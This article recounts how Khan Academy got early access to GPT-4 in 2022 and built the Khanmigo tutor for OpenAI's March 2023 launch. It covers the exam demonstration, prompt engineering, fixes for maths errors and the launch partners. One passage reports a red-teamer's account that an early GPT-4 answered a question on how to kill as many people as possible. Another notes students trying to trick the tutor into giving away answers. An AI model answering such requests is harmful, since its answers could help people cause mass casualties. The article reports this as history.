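# Sal Khan's early access to GPT-4 and the Khan Academy–OpenAI partnership

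## Why OpenAI approached Khan Academy in 2022

In the summer of 2022, the AI company OpenAI offered Khan Academy, an American education nonprofit, a private look at its unreleased model GPT-4. Khan Academy's staff tried the model in secret, dropped their existing product plans, and built a tutoring chatbot called Khanmigo on it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it named Khan Academy as a launch partner. Accounts of how this began come mainly from the people involved, especially Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, who has told the story many times, with dates that do not all agree.

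### From family tutoring to a bank of questions

In 2004 Khan was a hedge-fund analyst in Boston, and his twelve-year-old cousin Nadia, in New Orleans, was having trouble with maths. He offered to tutor her after work by phone and instant messaging. Word got round the family, and within a year he was teaching nearly a dozen cousins, as Khan (2024) recounts in *Brave New Words*, a book about AI in education. He wrote web software that set practice problems and tracked what each cousin had mastered. At a friend's suggestion, he also began posting video lessons on YouTube. By 2009 the site had 50,000 learners a month, and Khan set it up as a nonprofit. By the time of the book, it had more than 250 employees and, by its own count, more than 150 million learners.

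Khan Academy was built on the idea that students should learn at their own pace. A teacher with thirty students usually has to start the next topic while some are still lost on the last one, whereas a tutor can wait. But a human tutor for every child costs far too much, and Khan had hoped for years that software might do part of the job, which made him an obvious person to show a conversational AI. Although his videos had made him famous, OpenAI's first practical request concerned Khan Academy's exercises, which included thousands of college-level biology questions.

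### OpenAI and its language models

According to The Information, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in 2015. By 2022 Altman was chief executive and Brockman was president. Brockman had previously been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI was well known to people who followed AI, but not to many others until it released the public chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, some months after writing to Khan.

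OpenAI was known largely for its language models, programs that learn from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. The user writes a prompt, such as a question or a set of instructions, and the model continues from there. Khan traces the idea to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1948 generated rough English by counting which words tend to follow which. Modern models replace the counting with a neural network. Engineers measure the network's size in parameters, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. By Khan's figures, OpenAI's first GPT model (2018) had more than 100 million parameters, GPT-2 (2019) had more than a billion, and GPT-3 (2020) had more than 175 billion.

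Khan guesses that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters. OpenAI has not made the number public, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware, computing budget and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. The report does outline the training. OpenAI first pre-trained the model to predict text, then fine-tuned it with human feedback, using people's judgements of its answers to steer later ones.

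All these models hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. In its report, OpenAI says GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the company's own tests of factual accuracy, but still calls it "not fully reliable". OpenAI also warns that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model improves, because people who have found it right about things they know will trust it about things they don't. This risk applies directly to tutoring, since students mostly ask about things they don't know.

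### The approach of 2021

OpenAI may have first approached Khan before the summer of 2022. In *An Optimist's Account of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the journalist Josh Tyrangiel's book *AI for Good*, Barrett (2026) dates the company's approaches to "2021 and 2022". Barrett says Khan Academy was attracted by ChatGPT's ability to answer almost any question, but that cannot be right for 2021, when ChatGPT did not exist and OpenAI was offering GPT-3.

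In Khan's own accounts, which start with the 2022 email, OpenAI is still only proposing to talk about a possible collaboration, so no partnership can have come out of 2021. His opinion of GPT-3 is probably enough to explain this. He thought it was "cool" when he saw it, but could not see how Khan Academy would apply it. It wrote credible prose, but he thought it had no real grasp of knowledge, could not reason logically, and did not reliably get facts right, all of which a tutor needs to do. The Computer History Museum's *Sal Khan on AI + Education* (2025) describes him dismissing early ChatGPT as "just not very good", but he must mean an earlier model here too, because the same account places this before he saw GPT-4.

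### The email and its two purposes

The message that led to the partnership came from Brockman and Altman together. Khan gives two reasons for it. First, OpenAI's leaders expected GPT-4 to excite people and quite possibly unnerve them, so they wanted to release it alongside a few trusted partners with real, socially useful applications, and Khan Academy was the first organisation they thought of. Critics have since described this as borrowing Khan's reputation. Second, OpenAI wanted help measuring the model because it needed to demonstrate that GPT-4 could reason and handle knowledge, and it had college-level biology in mind as the subject.

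The order of the two reasons varies between accounts. The book gives the search for partners first. In the *Sal Khan* episode of the podcast Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates (2023), Khan says that there were two reasons and begins with biology, but Gates interrupts with a story of his own and Khan never gives the second. On PBS in 2023, Khan mentioned only the wish for positive uses. Gizmodo, reporting on Khanmigo after the launch, wrote that OpenAI wanted its AI to pass standardised exams and was also looking for a few partners. Both reasons were part of Khan's account from the first months after the secrecy ended, so neither looks like a later addition. However, they are OpenAI's reasons as Khan remembers hearing them.

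According to the podcast, OpenAI asked whether it could use Khan Academy's large library of AP Biology questions to, in Khan's words, "either evaluate or train" the model. AP Biology is a US exam in college-level biology for high-school students, scored from 1 to 5. Khan asked what Khan Academy would get in return, and OpenAI answered, "Well, maybe you get access to the model."

In this account, unlike the usual one, OpenAI began by asking for something and could offer early access (the use of a model before its public release) in return. Khan initially doubted that they would find a joint project, and took the meeting partly because he respected OpenAI's earlier work. Two weeks later, Altman and Brockman showed him GPT-4 answering an AP Biology question and explaining its answer, and he lost his doubts during that meeting.

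### Bill Gates and the biology exam

OpenAI was thinking about biology because of Bill Gates. The Microsoft co-founder had been meeting with the OpenAI team since 2016, according to his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, available from SHRM. In mid-2022 he challenged them to train an AI to pass the AP Biology exam, including questions it hadn't been specifically trained to answer. He picked biology because the exam asks students to think critically as well as recall facts.

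Gates gave a blunter account, with more exact dates, when he spoke to Khan on Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates. He said that in June OpenAI "kept showing me this thing", which he regarded as an idiot savant of no practical use, and he told them he would pay no attention until it could score a 5. He expected that to give him about three years to work on HIV and malaria. But Altman and Brockman got back to him in late August and gave the demonstration at his house in early September, in front of about thirty people.

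The model got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right. According to GeekWire's report on Gates's essay, the model also did extremely well on the open-ended questions, which an independent expert graded. It scored a 5 overall. Someone then asked it what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought its answer was probably better than most people in the room would have given. He has ranked the evening alongside the first time he saw a graphical user interface, the windows-and-icons design that guided Microsoft's work for about fifteen years.

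Gates was hardly a neutral judge, as Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, but exam results that OpenAI later published agree with what he saw. GPT-4 scored a 5 in AP Biology, a grade that about 15 per cent of human candidates reach. Gates had chosen the exam as a difficult test, but the older GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, already scored a 4. The improvement was much larger in some other subjects, from 1 to 4 in the harder of the two AP calculus exams and from 2 to 5 in macroeconomics. Both men were struck by more than the biology score. Gates talks about GPT-4's fluency and apparent understanding, and Khan about its explanations.

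Khan did not know at first why he was looking at a biology question. According to the book, he learned the reason about two months later, when he visited Gates to report on Khan Academy's work.

### When it happened

Khan Academy's people could not discuss these events at the time because they had signed a non-disclosure agreement covering the model. The reported dates therefore come from memory and vary by several months.

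In his book, Khan dates the email to four months before the release of ChatGPT and seven months before GPT-4's. In an interview with the newsletter When You Wonder, about three years after Khanmigo's launch, he said it came six months before ChatGPT. According to a summary of his 2023 conversation with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, *AI & GPT-4 Revolutionize Education With Sal Khan*, OpenAI got in touch in July or August and Khan got access in August. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, recalled in Education Week (2025) that OpenAI had "just finished training" the model it demonstrated, but she gave no month.

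| Account | Event | Timing as told | Date this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan, in the book | Email | Four months before ChatGPT, seven before GPT-4 | End of July to mid-August |
| When You Wonder | Email | Six months before ChatGPT | About the end of May |
| *AI & GPT-4 Revolutionize Education With Sal Khan* | First contact | July or August | July or August |
| *AI & GPT-4 Revolutionize Education With Sal Khan* | First access | August | August |
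| Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates | First contact | "A couple of weeks" before the first training ended | Mid-July to mid-August |
| Education Week | Demonstration | Just after training ended | August or soon after |

The last two rows depend on a date from OpenAI's technical report rather than from anyone's memory of the partnership. The report states that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. If Khan is right that the first contact came a couple of weeks before that, it fell between the middle of July and the middle of August. The demonstration two weeks later would then have taken place at about the time training ended, as DiCerbo remembers. The book's "four months" and "seven months" also give dates in those few weeks.

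The end of May is at least six weeks too early for a model a couple of weeks from completion. It also comes before June, when Gates says he set the challenge, so OpenAI would have been collecting biology questions for a test that nobody had yet proposed. An early date would be possible if OpenAI showed Khan a partly trained version, since developers save working copies of a model during training, but neither Khan nor DiCerbo describes this. "Six months" is more likely a round number that has become less accurate over the years.

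The Diamandis summary also says that Khan was under the NDA for six months before GPT-4's release, which would put its start in mid-September, about a month after he is supposed to have had access. The six months may be another round number, or the paperwork for the wider team may have come later. Gizmodo's "nearly half a year ago", written after the launch, suggests the autumn and is the hardest to reconcile with the other accounts. An email in late July or early August and a demonstration in August would contradict the fewest accounts. On that timeline, Khan probably saw GPT-4 answer biology questions shortly before Gates did.

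### What became of the questions

Using a question bank to evaluate a model is very different from using it to train one. If a model has trained on a question, a correct answer doesn't prove much, because the model may have memorized it. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on Khan Academy's AP Biology exercises, it would have been preparing the model for the exam that Gates wanted it to pass without specific preparation.

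OpenAI says it did no specific training for the exams in its report, but a minority of the exam questions were in the training data. It therefore ran each exam again without those questions and published the lower of the two scores. The exams came from publicly available materials, so the published 5 does not appear to depend on Khan Academy's private questions.

The timing also suggests that OpenAI wanted the questions for evaluation rather than training. The vast majority of GPT-4's pre-training data stops in September 2021, almost a year before the email to Khan. The GPT-4 Technical Report attributes the model's exam ability mainly to pre-training and finds that later fine-tuning made little difference to it. Questions that arrived a couple of weeks before the end of the training run could hardly have taught the model biology, but they could have been very useful for testing its knowledge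 of the subject before the evening at Gates's house.

This is an inference. Khan reports the request but does not say whether Khan Academy handed over the questions or what OpenAI did with them. OpenAI describes its data only as "publicly available" material and material licensed from third parties. Khan Academy's exercises could therefore be in the fine-tuning data, and pages from its free website could be in the text that OpenAI gathered from the internet long before it wrote to Khan.

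The terms of the deal are just as unclear. When Khan describes the offer, in the book's introduction and in the conversation with Gates, he mentions the NDA and the access but no licence for the questions and no payment in either direction. He tells Gates that his team, once it had the model, worried that the costs of using it were "not trivial", but does not say who was paying those costs.

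## Testing GPT-4 in secret and deciding to build on it

### The biology question

Altman and Brockman opened the meeting with a multiple-choice question from the website of the College Board, which runs the AP exams. They asked Khan for the answer, and he said C. They then gave the question to GPT-4 through a chat window, and a moment later it also chose C. Khan writes that he got goosebumps but said nothing at first, because the model might just have been lucky.

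A random guess had a one in four or five chance of being right. The question was also on a public website, so it could have been in GPT-4's training data, and an ordinary answer key would have given the same answer. So Khan asked for the reasoning. Brockman typed the request, and within seconds GPT-4 gave an explanation that Khan found clear, thorough and as conversational as a person's. When he asked why the other options were wrong, the model explained that too. Khan then asked whether it could write an original AP-level question, and it wrote one, followed by ten more. When he told the story on Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates, however, he said he asked for the ten directly and thought they were "all pretty good" as they appeared.

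A question bank can mark an answer and display a prewritten explanation, but a student who doesn't follow the explanation has nobody to ask. Students also pick wrong options for different reasons, and a tutor has to deal with the particular mistake. Preparing a note for every wrong option of every question would take writers a very long time, but GPT-4 produced such notes on request. It could also keep producing questions after a student had finished the bank.

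Khan told the two men, "This changes everything." Altman was more careful, saying that the model was not perfect yet and that educators might want to use it if "we get it right".

Writing new questions has proved to be a weak point for AI, though this part of the demonstration must have looked especially valuable to an organisation that employs people to write them. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, written about three years after Khanmigo's launch, Khan concedes that AI is not good at writing "standards-aligned content on the fly", meaning material that matches what schools must teach in each grade. He now thinks it works far better alongside expert-written content. Ten questions can look fine on a quick read and still be too easy, have two defensible answers, or test something outside the course.

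A person or model can give a good explanation without fully understanding it. Garlikov (2026), in *Review of Brave new words*, recalls a visiting Princeton student who gave his philosophy class the perfect textbook answer, then found under the other students' questioning that he understood it less well than he had thought. Garlikov was writing about people, but follow-up questions test a model in the same way. Khan asked GPT-4 several, all on a subject OpenAI had chosen because of Gates's challenge. When he and his colleagues tested it further, they began to find hallucinations and maths errors.

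The meeting could not show how reliable the model was, because GPT-4 gives different answers to the same prompt. In an interview with Hess (2025), *Can an AI-Powered Tutor Produce Meaningful Results?*, DiCerbo, the chief learning officer, said, "You can't just test a prompt once and call it a day." The meeting also did not test whether the model's explanation would help a student learn biology, because no one in the room was learning it and Khan had worked out the answer before the model gave it. Testing that takes real students and a good deal of time. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reports on a large study in which access to Khanmigo added nothing to the maths gains from Khan Academy practice alone.

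### A weekend in Slack

OpenAI gave Khan and DiCerbo a channel in Slack, a workplace messaging program, where they could message the model. Khan started the same afternoon, a Friday, and spent most of the weekend using it. After ten hours he tried to sleep and couldn't. DiCerbo told the product-design podcast CRAFTED that she was in the Phoenix airport when her access came through. She couldn't say aloud what she was looking at, so she and Khan were on the phone telling each other to "look at this". She dates getting access to September 2022, while Khan dates it to August and OpenAI gives only the year.

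They began with the things most people try. DiCerbo wrote poems for her partner. Khan had the model rewrite the Declaration of Independence as Donald Trump and then as Dr. Seuss (in the book he credits the Seuss version to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had not yet released). He had studied AI at MIT in the mid-1990s, when a program might fool a person for a few exchanges but never for a long conversation, and he wanted to see how long this one could keep going. He also had it act as a tutor in maths, science and languages, and it could lead the conversation in each role.

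Khan was impressed that the model answered the same question differently every time, which made it seem less like a machine with canned answers. DiCerbo came to see this variation as an engineering problem, because a school needs a tutor that behaves well with every student.

The model also made more maths mistakes than Khan liked. He noticed that it improved as he got better at prompting, which gave him hope. But a child stuck on an equation can't be expected to know how to prompt a language model, so Khan Academy would have to do that for them.

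### Getting it to stop giving answers

Within the first day, DiCerbo and Khan had a complaint for OpenAI. The model was great at answering questions, but they wanted a tutor that would help students find answers for themselves, because students who are simply given the answer skip the work they learn from.

OpenAI replied that they should type "help me find it myself" and then ask the question. DiCerbo calls this their first lesson in prompt engineering, the craft of wording instructions to a model. She told Hess that instructions of this kind had worked, so the "And it didn't" that follows in the published transcript of CRAFTED is probably a transcription error for "did". Her next words there also express amazement. In the example she gave Hess, the user tells the model that it is a Socratic tutor (one who teaches by asking questions), that the user is a student, and that it should lead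 the student to the answer without giving it. With these instructions, the model began doing some of the things good tutors do.

DiCerbo was amazed that the instructions were in English. Changing how educational software responded had always meant writing code, and now someone who knew about teaching could do it by describing what a teacher does. But the instructions did not work consistently, and DiCerbo says that getting the behaviour they wanted every time took far more than three sentences.

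A prompt also affects only the product that contains it. A student using the model without that prompt can ask for the answer or a whole essay. Khan told a Fortune conference that he and his colleagues had realised in their first weekend with the model that it "could be used to cheat" (Sternlicht, 2023, *Khan Academy's founder says AI 'coaches' will soon submit essays to teachers*). In the book, he reasons that any model able to tutor a student in writing could also do the writing, and that students might rely on it instead of developing their own skills.

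Early GPT-4 may have been unusually compliant. Nathan Labenz, who tested a version for OpenAI before release, recalls in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg* that it did whatever the user asked "with basically no hesitation", and would even answer a question about how to kill as many people as possible. Khan Academy may have had a different version, but if it had the same one, its staff were considering GPT-4 for children while working with a model that refused almost nothing.

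### Thirty more testers and a hackathon

By Sunday Khan wanted more people to try GPT-4. He and DiCerbo were under a strict NDA, but they persuaded OpenAI to give access to about 30 colleagues, including engineers, content creators, educators and researchers. Khan told Gates that about 40 people were under the NDA. More may have joined later, or he may have been rounding up. Most of Khan Academy's staff were not allowed to know what these colleagues were working on.

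Khan Academy had already scheduled a hackathon for about two weeks after the first look. It holds these week-long events once or twice a year, and everyone, engineer or not, stops their normal work to build anything that might serve the organisation's mission. This time the thirty worked on GPT-4. They tried having it answer questions while a student watched a video, give feedback on a piece of writing, debate students, and chat as literary and historical figures. They also tried a writing assistant that would work on an essay with the student instead of producing it, and lesson plans for teachers. Khan remembers somebody thinking of another use every ten minutes.

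Some of these ideas suited an unreliable model better than others. A debating partner can make a student think even when it gets something wrong, but an algebra tutor that gets a step wrong teaches the student the mistake. Having the model play a historical figure is riskier than it looks, because the student may believe the real person did something the model invented.

Khan Academy held a company-wide "Hack-AI-thon" in January 2023, according to a timeline it prepared for a presentation, but Khan uses almost the same name in his book for the 2022 event. There were most likely two hackathons, a secret one for the NDA group in early autumn 2022 and another for all staff in January. DiCerbo clearly means the earlier one when she describes how Khan Academy decided to build a product.

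### The arguments over building it

Khan said on the podcast Masters of Scale that he was "definitely all in", but some of the staff thought Khan Academy should leave the technology alone. We know their objections from Khan, who won the argument, but he doesn't make them sound foolish.

The model's facts were unreliable and its maths was poor, which was a problem for a tutor from an organisation that began with maths lessons. OpenAI later traced part of the trouble to the model's training data. The model could also introduce bias. It was expensive to run, and this was a new kind of expense for Khan Academy, whose mission is to teach for free. A video costs about the same to make however many people watch it, but a chatbot costs more with every reply. Staff asked what would happen if a student had an inappropriate conversation with the AI, and what would happen to the personal information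 that students typed into it. Khan also worried about addiction, fraud and people losing their jobs.

His main answer was that staying out would not stop any of this. Microsoft, Google, Meta and governments were investing heavily in language models. Khan Academy could not decide whether the technology went ahead, but it might have some influence over how schools used it. He also drew on his experience with YouTube, which many people had considered good only for wasting time when he began posting lessons there. He had come to believe that the time to explore a technology is while it is still getting good. He also still had his original hope of giving every student something like a personal tutor. In *Harnessing GPT-4 so that all students benefit*, his launch post for Khan Academy, he added that AI could deepen the digital divide if its benefits did not reach poorer students.

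The first argument is a good reason to get involved, but a weaker reason to get involved so quickly. Khan Academy could have kept testing GPT-4 and waited to see how other chatbots fared in schools. The YouTube comparison has a common flaw, since people remember the toys that became useful and forget the others.

Khan told his team to write down each risk and design a feature to reduce it, while they carried on building. This approach suits cheating and inappropriate conversations fairly well, because software can record chats and show them to a teacher. False statements are harder to handle, since students often can't recognize them and so have no reason to report them. The worries Khan recalls about students were mostly that they would rely on the AI too much, but by 2025 DiCerbo was telling Hess that the biggest challenge was getting students to engage with it properly at all.

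DiCerbo says that at the end of the hackathon, Khan Academy took its product plan for the next six months and "threw it away". She doesn't describe the plan, so it's unclear what Khan Academy gave up. OpenAI already had a March release in mind for GPT-4 and asked whether Khan Academy would launch something at the same time. Khan Academy agreed.

The promise didn't specify the "something", but it tied a small nonprofit's schedule to another company's release date. DiCerbo says the team spent September and October deciding what to build and making basic prototypes, then began serious design and building in November. Khan and the Khan Academy timeline both date the start of rapid prototyping later, to December, though Khan also says "January". That left two to five months to build a product for children with a model that still made arithmetic mistakes.

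### The release of ChatGPT

Khan Academy had already committed to building on GPT-4 when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Khan says the model he had used under NDA that autumn was more advanced than the first ChatGPT, and in the interview published as *ChatGPT* (2023), he says it was better at maths in particular. Rapid prototyping picked up in the weeks after the release, but neither he nor DiCerbo gives ChatGPT as the reason, and the March deadline would be enough to explain it.

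ChatGPT changed attitudes in the schools that Khan Academy hoped to supply. Teachers who might never have thought about language models now knew them as a way to cheat, and New York City's education department banned the chatbot. Some people feared that students could cheat without getting caught, and Khan later said that "to some degree, that's not false".

ChatGPT also gave him something he could discuss publicly while GPT-4 was still secret. In January 2023, about two months before launching his own chatbot, he spoke at a webinar held by Harvard's education school and called ChatGPT "a huge artificial elephant in the room". The Harvard Crimson reported that he described New York's ban as a "knee-jerk reaction" and said the technology could transform what platforms like Khan Academy do.

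## Building the tutor and launching it with GPT-4 in March 2023

### Working with OpenAI from December

Khan Academy and OpenAI made little headway together from September to December 2022, according to Shawn Jansepar, Khan Academy's director of engineering at the launch. In *Scaling AI in Education* (2024), a talk to AI engineers, he recalled a lot of "what are you doing?" in those months. The two organizations then agreed to build quick prototypes together and to red-team them, deliberately trying to make a model fail or misbehave to find its faults.

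OpenAI assigned a product manager to the project, and the teams began meeting daily. In December Khan drove about eight colleagues in his minivan from Mountain View to OpenAI's offices, where they did some red-teaming. DiCerbo told CRAFTED. about the trip but did not say what they tried or which faults they found. The tutor began as a Chrome extension, according to the episode notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Revolution in Education with Shawn Jansepar*. A browser extension can add a chat window to a website without changing the site itself, which would have suited an experiment meant to be kept secret from most of the staff.

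Jansepar and DiCerbo disagree about when Khan Academy committed to the March launch. Jansepar says it did so after the December prototypes, once the team liked how the tutor felt on the site, while DiCerbo says it did so at the end of the first hackathon, in the autumn. Both may be right, because Khan Academy at first promised only to launch "something" and may have decided what that would be after building the prototypes.

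According to Jansepar, the company-wide hackathon in January 2023 was meant to produce more features, and Khan Academy tried to ship the best of them in March. Neither DiCerbo nor Jansepar explains how the whole staff could work on a secret model. OpenAI may have relaxed the NDA by then, or most people may have used ChatGPT instead.

Jansepar says the team managed the schedule by giving up some of its perfectionism. It judged features by demonstrations, made reversible decisions quickly, and deliberated at length only over things like safety. The code suffered, and staff hacked prompts together. They tested the maths tutoring well but had no test cases for the activity in which students chat with a historical figure. To test a new model there, someone who knew the activity would try it and judge the results.

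### The sample dialogues

GPT-4 tended to go back to answering questions even when the prompt told it to ask them. DiCerbo reread research by Micki Chi and Art Graesser on what human tutors do, along with a paper covering 17 years of work on AutoTutor, an earlier computer tutor. Khan Academy then wrote more than 100 examples of the tutor-student exchanges it wanted, as she explains in a post that Yamkovenko quotes in *Top AI-in-Education Moments of 2023*.

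Jansepar says a few members of Khan Academy's content team worked inside OpenAI and helped fine-tune GPT-4, by reinforcement learning, on a hundred maths tutoring examples. These are probably the examples DiCerbo describes, though she doesn't mention training and hers may not all have been about maths. The notes to Jansepar's Cognitive Revolution interview also credit Khan Academy with helping to fine-tune GPT-4.

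Khan Academy's software has to resend its prompt with every student message because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. Fine-tuning on examples changes the parameters, so the model keeps the new behaviour without being prompted for it.

OpenAI described one form of this training in its account of a project with the government of Iceland. A tester gives GPT-4 a prompt, the model generates four possible replies, and the tester chooses among them. The training then makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. For a tutor, the tester would prefer a reply that asks the student for the next step over one that states the answer. Jansepar doesn't say whether Khan Academy's people chose among replies in this way, wrote ideal replies, or did both.

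A hundred dialogues could show a model how a tutor behaves, but they could hardly teach it algebra, since all of OpenAI's fine-tuning did little to improve GPT-4's exam results. DiCerbo noticed that newer versions of GPT-4 followed her instructions better. But OpenAI spent six months adjusting the model with material from many sources, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from Khan Academy's dialogues.

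Khanmigo continued to depend heavily on prompts. DiCerbo described Khan Academy's prompt template at a webinar about five weeks after the launch, according to djplaner's notes in *Building AI applications based on learning research*. The template specifies the model's role, its audience, the activity, and what the model should always and never do. It ends with examples, so some of the sample dialogues may also have gone into prompts. The software also gave the model the student's current page and level in the course.

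Khanmigo probably used the same GPT-4 as OpenAI's other customers and received Khan Academy's exercises through the prompt. Popular Science's *A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 will be 'teaching' thousands of kids* reported in 2023, probably mistakenly, that Khanmigo ran on a version of GPT-4 trained on Khan Academy's educational content. In mid-2024, Jansepar still listed fine-tuning among the next steps for making the tutor more accurate, which would be odd if Khanmigo already used a specially trained model.

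According to djplaner, Khan Academy sent OpenAI only anonymous data, and OpenAI agreed not to train on it. DiCerbo had mixed feelings about this agreement, because training on real conversations with students could have improved the models.

### Getting the maths right

A language model multiplies by predicting the digits of the answer, whereas a calculator follows a fixed procedure. As DiCerbo explains in *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates*, the most probable number is not always the correct one. A model's training data will have included 7 × 8 = 56 many times, but it may never have included 3,847 × 629.

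Some of GPT-4's early mistakes came from a simpler problem in its training data. Khan and his team had been looking for ways round the bad maths. When they told OpenAI about it, the company found "bad math labeling" in the data, according to Gizmodo's *Khan Academy Head Wants AI to Assist Kids*, and fixed it before the launch. Khan doesn't explain the phrase, but it suggests that some wrong solutions were labelled as correct, so the training encouraged mistakes. GPT-4 had finished its main training in August 2022, before Khan Academy could have done much testing, so the bad labels were probably in the fine-tuning data, which OpenAI could correct without rebuilding the model from scratch.

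Khan Academy's own first remedy, also before the launch, was to prompt the model to think through the problem step by step. DiCerbo says this helped a little. It works because a model predicts each word from all the preceding text, including its own. Once it has written the intermediate steps, it only has to get from the last step to the answer, which is much easier than answering the question in one go.

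The next remedy was to have the model write notes before replying to the student. In his April 2023 TED talk, *How AI Could Save (Not Destroy) Education*, Khan showed one of these hidden "thoughts" and credited the idea to an OpenAI researcher. In that note, the model wrote that the student's answer differed from its own and that it should ask how the student reached that answer without announcing a mistake. Khan Academy also gave the model the correct answer to the exercise to check its work against.

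Hidden notes let the model work through the problem before it judges the student's answer, without showing the student algebra that gives away the solution. If the model opens with "Great job!" and does the working afterwards, the working comes too late to affect the verdict. Khan said that accuracy "went up dramatically" but gave no figures. He described the notes as part of the six or seven months of work behind the Khanmigo people were already using, so they were almost certainly in place at the launch.

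Khan Academy extended the notes after the launch. By mid-2024, according to Jansepar, the software was sending the model two requests. The first was to write out how the student might have reached their answer and how they should have reached it. The second included those notes and was for advice on how to tutor the student.

The calculator also came after the launch. Gizmodo noted in 2023 that GPT-4 had none built in, and Khan Academy announced one only at the end of its first full pilot school year, in *Why We're Deeply Invested in Making AI Better at Math Tutoring*. When the software detects that a reply needs arithmetic, it sends it to a calculator written in Python. This takes five or six seconds, while Khanmigo bobs its head above the words "doing math". DiCerbo asked a girl using it whether the wait was too long, and she said no, because she sometimes took a while to do maths too.

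A calculator can't tell whether a student has reasoned correctly. Khan Academy admitted that Khanmigo sometimes got the calculation right and still misjudged the student's work. DiCerbo has also found that models tend to praise wrong answers. In a comparison Jansepar showed, ChatGPT told a student they had correctly multiplied out a bracket by negative four when they hadn't, while Khanmigo caught the mistake. He picked the example for a talk about Khanmigo, so it shows the kind of mistake the hidden notes are meant to prevent but is little evidence of how often they succeed.

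### A worked example: 2 × 5/12

Nagel's *Khan Academy Pilots GPT-4 Powered Tool Khanmigo for Teachers* describes a demonstration video from the launch in which a student asks for the answer to 2 × 5/12. A chatbot that simply answers questions would give the correct answer, 10/12, which simplifies to 5/6, and the student could copy it down without learning anything about fractions.

Khanmigo said it was important to learn to solve problems yourself and asked what the student thought they needed to do. The student replied that the numbers needed the same denominator. Khanmigo called this a good thought but said "you don't need to find a common denominator because you're multiplying", and asked, "What else could you try?"

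To reply like this, a tutor first has to work out the answer, which is 2 × 5/12 = 10/12, or 5/6. The student has given only a method, with no number to compare with 5/6, so the tutor also has to work out where the method came from. Finding a common denominator is the rule for adding and subtracting fractions, and the student has most likely applied it to multiplication.

The tutor then has to decide whether the method is actually wrong. Writing 2 as 24/12 and multiplying gives 24/12 × 5/12 = 120/144, which is also 5/6. The student would have done extra work and still been right. But they might also carry over the rest of the addition rule and keep the 12 on the bottom, which gives 120/12, or 10. So "you don't need to" describes the mistake better than "you can't." Finally, the tutor has to choose a reply that deals with the mix-up without mentioning 5/6.

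The arithmetic here is simple enough to do without a calculator. Almost all the difficulty is in understanding the student, which Khanmigo did well. Its teaching was a bit less impressive. It immediately told the student why the method didn't fit, although according to the note Khan showed at TED, it should have asked the student to explain first. "What else could you try?" also doesn't much help a student who has just offered their only idea. A human tutor might have asked what two lots of five twelfths would look like.

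### Launch day

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it that day, while developers had to join a waitlist. iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4, Set to Power Duolingo Max, Khan Academy* listed six early adopters: Khan Academy, the language-learning app Duolingo, Be My Eyes, Morgan Stanley, Stripe and the government of Iceland. Microsoft confirmed that its new Bing search engine had been running on GPT-4, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases major new chatbot engine*.

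Duolingo was the OpenAI partner closest in purpose to Khan Academy. It had been working with OpenAI since September 2022, according to Analytics India Magazine, so Khan Academy was not the only education partner with a long head start. Duolingo used GPT-4 for a conversation partner called Role Play and for Explain My Answer, which tells learners why they made a mistake. It was already selling both to learners of Spanish and French in a new subscription, according to OpenAI's *Duolingo*.

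Be My Eyes, a Danish company that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, was building an assistant to describe the pictures its users sent. It had started testing with a few employees only in early February, according to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*. The payments company Stripe had taken 100 employees off their normal jobs to think of uses for GPT-4. They came up with 50 and judged 15 of the prototypes strong candidates, including tools for answering developers' questions and spotting fraud, according to OpenAI's *Stripe* (2023). The bank Morgan Stanley was testing a research tool with 300 of its financial advisers. The tool did in seconds what could take them more than half an hour, according to Fortune (2023).

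Like Khan Academy, Iceland contributed to GPT-4 as well as using it. Iceland wanted a model that could write its language properly, but GPT-4 still made grammatical mistakes in Icelandic and got cultural facts wrong, so a local technology company assembled 40 volunteers to help train it.

OpenAI was fairly cautious on its own page about Khan Academy, which it headed with a promise to explore GPT-4's "potential" in a limited pilot. It described Khanmigo as a virtual tutor for students and a classroom assistant for teachers, and said GPT-4's most important ability was perhaps asking each student individual questions. OpenAI also said GPT-4 "may soon" help students see why a subject mattered to them, and that Khan Academy was going to test whether the model could give teachers a daily snapshot of their class. DiCerbo called the technology transformative, but said Khan Academy was testing it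 to find out "if it can be used effectively for learning and teaching".

In his announcement, which also asked for donations, Khan said that administrators from public schools serving poor children had seen the tool a few weeks earlier and given it one of the most positive reactions he had ever had to a demonstration. He said people in the pilot could get help with maths and programming, prepare for AP exams, practise vocabulary, write a story with the AI, interview Cleopatra or Jane Austen, and debate whether schools should ban AI. Teachers could have it draft lesson plans and exit tickets, the short questions that students answer at the end of a class.

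Khan Academy warned in the same announcement that the AI could make things up and make mistakes in maths. But Khan also said without qualification that Khanmigo does not give students answers, which no one could guarantee with a model that responds differently each time. DiCerbo told CRAFTED. that some students soon tested this by trying to get Pythagoras, in the historical-figure activity, to explain his theorem. Khan Academy had to add more restrictions.

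### The terms of the pilot

Khan Academy first admitted a small number of teachers, students and donors. It invited the more than 500 school districts and schools it already worked with to opt in through Khan Labs, a new area of the site for experiments. Everyone else could join a waitlist. Khan planned to let in several thousand people from the list in the following weeks, according to Local News Matters.

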